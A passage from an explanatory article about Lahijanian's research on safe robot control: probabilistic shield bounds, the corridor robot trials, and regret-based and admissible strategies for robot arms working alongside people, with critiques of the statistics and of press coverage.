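The new probabilistic bounds are about ten to twenty-five times tighter than the older probabilistic ones, but only about three to four and a half times tighter than the older certain bound. The theorem behind them covers each point separately, while a barrier or shield needs a bound that holds throughout a region at once. The paper uses the largest bound in the region, which doesn't by itself justify extending the guarantee from single points to the whole region. The certain bound does hold everywhere at once if *B* is right, so 0.923 is a better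 supported figure for the pendulum than 0.999.

Zhang and Soudjani (2026), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, object that Reed and colleagues' method requires noise that is bounded and simply adds to the motion. Their alternative estimates the transition probabilities directly and needs neither condition. However, its guarantees are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the data grow without limit. The error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(3+*d*)) for *n* data points and *d* dimensions, so halving it takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six. Reed and Lahijanian bound the noise in their shields because a system with unbounded noise will eventually leave any bounded safe region, and no controller could guarantee safety forever.

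Other researchers are trying to estimate the norm itself. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) compares the unknown function with randomly generated ones, but must assume that their norms follow the same distribution. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes inferring the norm from how quickly the approximation error falls as samples are added. Either approach could make *B* less arbitrary, but both rely on an assumption about how the function behaves between the samples.

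Even a correct value of *B* applies only to the system that produced the data. The group addresses this by collecting more data during operation, which can help with the wet corridor floor only after the robot has driven on it.

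## Experiments with robots and people

Nearly all the systems described so far existed only in a computer, but Lahijanian has also run his controllers on physical robots. The main difficulties were an unreliable robot in Boston and, at Boulder, a person who could reach into the workspace and undo the robot's work.

### A small robot in foam corridors

*Motion Planning and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, a 2010 conference paper by Lahijanian, Wasniewski and colleagues, describes an indoor test course with nine corridors and five intersections. The researchers built the walls from interlocking pieces of foam so that they could rearrange them. The robot, a small wheeled iRobot Create, carried a laptop, a laser range finder and a radio-tag reader. Four simple programs steered it, one for following a corridor and three for going left, right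 or straight on at an intersection. A turn could fail, for instance when the laser readings missed the opening of the side corridor.

The result of a turn also depends on where the robot came from, because that determines which way it faces. The researchers therefore made each state of their Markov decision process a pair of regions, the one the robot had just left and the one it was in. This gave 34 states. They estimated the transition probabilities from 500 simulated attempts at each action in each state, then checked four of these distributions, chosen at random, on the real robot.

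Each region had labels such as "safe", "relatively safe" and "unsafe", and some held medical supplies. The stricter of two specifications was

(safe ∨ (relatively safe ∧ supplies)) U destination

so the robot could pass through a relatively safe region only if there were supplies in it. The looser one dropped the condition about supplies. For each specification the researchers computed the strategy with the highest probability of success, simulated it 500 times and ran it 35 times on the robot:

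| Specification | Predicted | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 (8 of 35) |
| Looser | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 (22 of 35) |

The robot succeeded in 8 of 35 trials, about as many as the theory had predicted. Even the best available strategy can have a low probability of success if the robot often misses its turns.

Thirty-five runs are too few to establish agreement as close as it appears. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.12 to 0.39 for the stricter specification and 0.46 to 0.77 for the looser one. The authors concluded from standard statistical tests that the experiments matched the simulations "with a minimum certainty of 0.95". This overstates the result, because the tests only failed to find a significant difference, and with so few runs they could have missed quite a large one.

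The method also assumes that the robot always knows which region it is in. On the test course it did, because lines of radio tags marked the region boundaries. The authors call the assumption "not overly restrictive" for indoor navigation, but elsewhere in the same paper they call it "restrictive". Both descriptions seem fair, since tags are easy to put in a corridor but of little use underwater. Without tags, the robot would have to act on probabilities about its own position, and no one had yet solved the problem of generating a strategy from a temporal-logic formula for such models.

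In 2011, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta extended the method to nested requirements in *Control of Markov Decision Processes from PCTL specifications* and tested it in the simulator. They gave the full account in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2012). One of its specifications requires the robot to reach a destination while avoiding unsafe regions and any region from which its next move would enter a relatively safe one with probability 0.50 or more. On a larger course with 52 states, the predicted probability of success was 0.152 and the simulated rate was 0.118. For a task with two destinations in sequence, the figures were 0.259 and 0.244. They attribute the small gaps to transitions that still depended on more of the robot's route than the model recorded.

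They tried these more complex tasks only in simulation. Computing a strategy took about 0.06 seconds, but the simulations needed to build the model took about eight hours. In Lahijanian's later Boston work, building the model also took much longer than computing a strategy.

### Robot arms that assume the worst

A person who moves a block off the table is harder to model than a slipping wheel, because nobody knows the probabilities of the person's actions. Lahijanian, Kavraki and Vardi modeled the problem as a game in work that began at Rice and continued after Lahijanian left for Oxford. The robot and the person take turns, and the robot looks for a winning strategy, one that finishes the task whatever the person does.

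A 2017 paper by Keliang He, Lahijanian, Kavraki and Vardi applied synthesis to robot arms with limited resources. *Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022) describes synthesis as starting from a temporal-logic specification and a finite model of where the blocks and the gripper can be. The model simplifies by having the person and the robot take turns, but it can also cover them acting at the same time, provided the person moves faster than the robot.

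This strong guarantee leads the robot to avoid the person, even one who is willing to help. If the task is to build an arch from blocks and the person can reach only one side of the table, the robot builds on the other side, even if this takes more energy. In a 2021 paper, Wells, Kingston, Lahijanian, Kavraki and Vardi instead modeled the person as a random process, with probabilities estimated from past interactions. Their robot builds near the person if the person is likely to cooperate, based on those interactions. Muvvala and colleagues object that such data are generally hard to obtain and that the model leaves out the person's objectives.

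### Choosing by regret

Muvvala and colleagues wanted a robot that could seek cooperation without data about the person and still be certain to finish. They used regret, which here is a number: what the robot's strategy cost, minus the least that any strategy could have cost against the same behavior by the person. For a robot strategy σ and a human strategy τ,

regret(σ, τ) = cost(σ, τ) − min over σ′ of cost(σ′, τ)

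The robot chooses the strategy whose largest regret, over everything the person might do, is smallest.

In this invented example, the robot can collaborate or work alone, and the person either helps or blocks:

| Robot's choice | Cost if the person helps | Cost if the person blocks | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Work alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

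A robot that guards against the worst case works alone, because its worst case is 6 alone and 8 if it collaborates, but a robot that minimizes its largest regret collaborates, which lowers that regret from 3 to 2.

In a single choice like this one, minimizing regret gives the same answer as assuming that the person is equally likely to help or block. Collaborating then costs 5.5 on average, compared with 6 for working alone. If a blocked attempt cost 10, the average would be 6.5, the largest regret from collaborating would be 4, and the robot would work alone. Using the rule therefore still involves an assumption about people, although it is a reasonable default for a robot that knows nothing about the person.

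The robot also has an energy budget that it must never exceed. With a budget of 7 in the example, it couldn't collaborate, since that might use 8. The budget preserves the guarantee from the Rice work. The robot risks collaborating with the person only while it has enough energy left in its budget to finish by itself.

In a longer task, the robot has to remember what the person has done so far, so the algorithm unrolls the game into a tree of all possible histories up to the budget. For the arch task, raising the budget from 10 to 18 increased the computing time from 405 to 898 seconds and the memory from about 6 to 22 gigabytes. Muvvala and Lahijanian acknowledged these "major computational issues" in *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023).

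### Doing one's best without a guarantee

Regret minimization still requires a winning strategy, and often none exists. If the person can reach every block and is willing to keep putting them back, no robot can be certain of building the arch. In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in August 2025, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) examine what the robot should do in such cases.

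Their answer is based on dominance. One strategy weakly dominates another if its cost is never higher, whatever the person does, and is lower for at least one thing the person might do. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. In the example above, collaborating and working alone are both admissible, because each has the lower cost with one kind of person. Working alone by a longer route, at a cost of 7, is not admissible, because the ordinary route always has a lower cost. Admissibility therefore rules out wasteful plans but, unlike regret, doesn't choose between collaborating and working alone.

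The paper proves that an admissible strategy always exists, but shows that such a strategy can be too optimistic, using a small game with three strategies. The first always reaches the goal at a cost of at most 10. The second has the same limit but can cost less if the other player helps, so it dominates the first. The third could finish at a cost of 1, but the other player can stop it from ever finishing. The second and third are both admissible. The paper would have the robot use the second, which it calls admissible winning because the strategy never gives up a guarantee of success while it has one.

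Computing these strategies is harder than computing ordinary winning ones. Before each move, the algorithm compares the least energy the robot could still use with the least it could have guaranteed at any earlier point, so the current position of the blocks isn't enough information. As with regret, the algorithm unrolls the game up to an energy budget. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the game if the budget is fixed.

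A second robot-arm example in the paper shows the danger of optimism. The robot can put a box where the person can't reach it, which takes more effort but guarantees that the robot completes the task. Under an admissible strategy, the robot may instead carry the box to the shared area, which takes less effort but lets the person force the robot to violate its specification. Under the admissible winning strategy, the robot always puts the box out of the person's reach.

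In *Admissibility Over Winning*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024) rank the robot's priorities. If the robot can guarantee success, it should complete the task and seek cooperation. If it can't, it should avoid violating the task and keep success possible. If it can't do that either, it should plan on the assumption that the person won't always make the worst possible move, a strategy they call "hopeful".

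Public accounts of the 2025 study conflate regret and admissibility. CU Boulder's *Robot regret* and the feature by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers both present regret as part of the new work, but the papers' results on regret date from 2022. The 2025 paper is about admissibility and mentions regret-minimizing admissible strategies only as future work.

The definition of an admissible strategy has no term for harm, although CU Boulder also describes such a strategy as one that minimizes harm, including harm to a person. The cost in the definition is the robot's energy, and the person's moves add nothing to it. A designer could add a safety rule to the specification, such as keeping the gripper away from a hand. But the specifications in the block examples concern only where the blocks go, so a robot could follow an admissible strategy perfectly and still hit someone.

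### The block-moving trials

In the 2022 trials, a Franka Emika Panda robot arm moved colored blocks on a table. Each action used 1 unit of energy on the side within the person's reach and 3 units on the other side. For the arch task, the robot had an energy budget of 10 units. It began building near the person, who took away one of the supports. It then built the arch on the far side, using 6 units in all. Working alone from the start would have used 4, so trying to cooperate wasted 2 units in this run.

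The other task was to line up three blocks, which would cost the robot 12 units alone or 2 with a cooperative person, out of a budget of 20. When the person interfered, the robot moved to the far side. The person then intervened in a way that made cooperation possible, and the robot returned and finished the job there. This is better evidence of flexibility than the arch, because one bad move by the person didn't stop the robot from cooperating later.

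The 2025 paper uses the arch again, but this time the robot has no winning strategy. The person may put a block back or do nothing, and the robot keeps trying within a budget of 13 units. Every action uses 1 unit except moving a cylinder, which uses 2. The robot may put either a box or the cylinder on top, but a more selective kind of admissible strategy always uses the box, which takes fewer units to move.

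These are filmed demonstrations. In the 2022 and 2025 papers, Muvvala and colleagues don't report the number of participants or runs, success rates, or ratings by the people involved. They measured computing time, memory and energy in the model's own units. In 2022 they found the robot's behavior "more intuitive and human-like", which may well be right, but they didn't test whether other people agree. The Boston trials are much stronger experiments because they had 70 counted runs and predictions to compare them with, though no person took part in the task.

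Lahijanian told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that in the videos the robot seems at some point to say "enough is enough" and carry on by itself. Ho said that the research was "still in the lab", though he could foresee real-world uses.

### Trust, and who adjusts to whom

The same feature mentions that a robot arm killed a worker at a South Korean vegetable-packing facility in 2023. Lahijanian wants robots to adapt to people. "We don't want humans to adjust themselves to the robot," he told CU Boulder, adding that a robot can't know whether it will meet a novice or an expert and needs a strategy for both. A game that allows for every human move suits this aim well. In a 2020 CU Boulder profile, he had also asked how a robot should react when a person makes a mistake. The game is less suited to that question because a mistake and deliberate obstruction can be the same move.

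Lahijanian also sees people and robots as complementary, with people bringing "intelligence, judgment, and flexibility" and robots bringing "precision, strength, and reliability". This view of people is more generous than his remark about spacecraft, where he called humans the usual source of errors. The 2025 arch task doesn't test the idea, since the person in it can only undo the robot's work or stand aside.

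At Oxford, Lahijanian had written about trust between people and robots. In *Social Trust* (2016), he and Kwiatkowska cited a fatal Tesla crash as evidence that better engineering alone won't produce a safe partnership between the two. They called for a formal theory of trust, developed with help from other disciplines. In a 2017 article, *Defining trust helps robots behave*, Lahijanian gave the example of a care robot whose owner's instructions conflict with other people's interests. He wanted a logic that could express requirements about trust, so that engineers could verify that a robot meets them or design one that does.

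The article raises questions, including how to measure trust and how trust changes over time, but doesn't present results. The block-moving work doesn't answer these questions. Its robot responds to what the person does with the blocks, but the model doesn't include the person's trust in the robot. None of these statements addresses the wider risks of AI.
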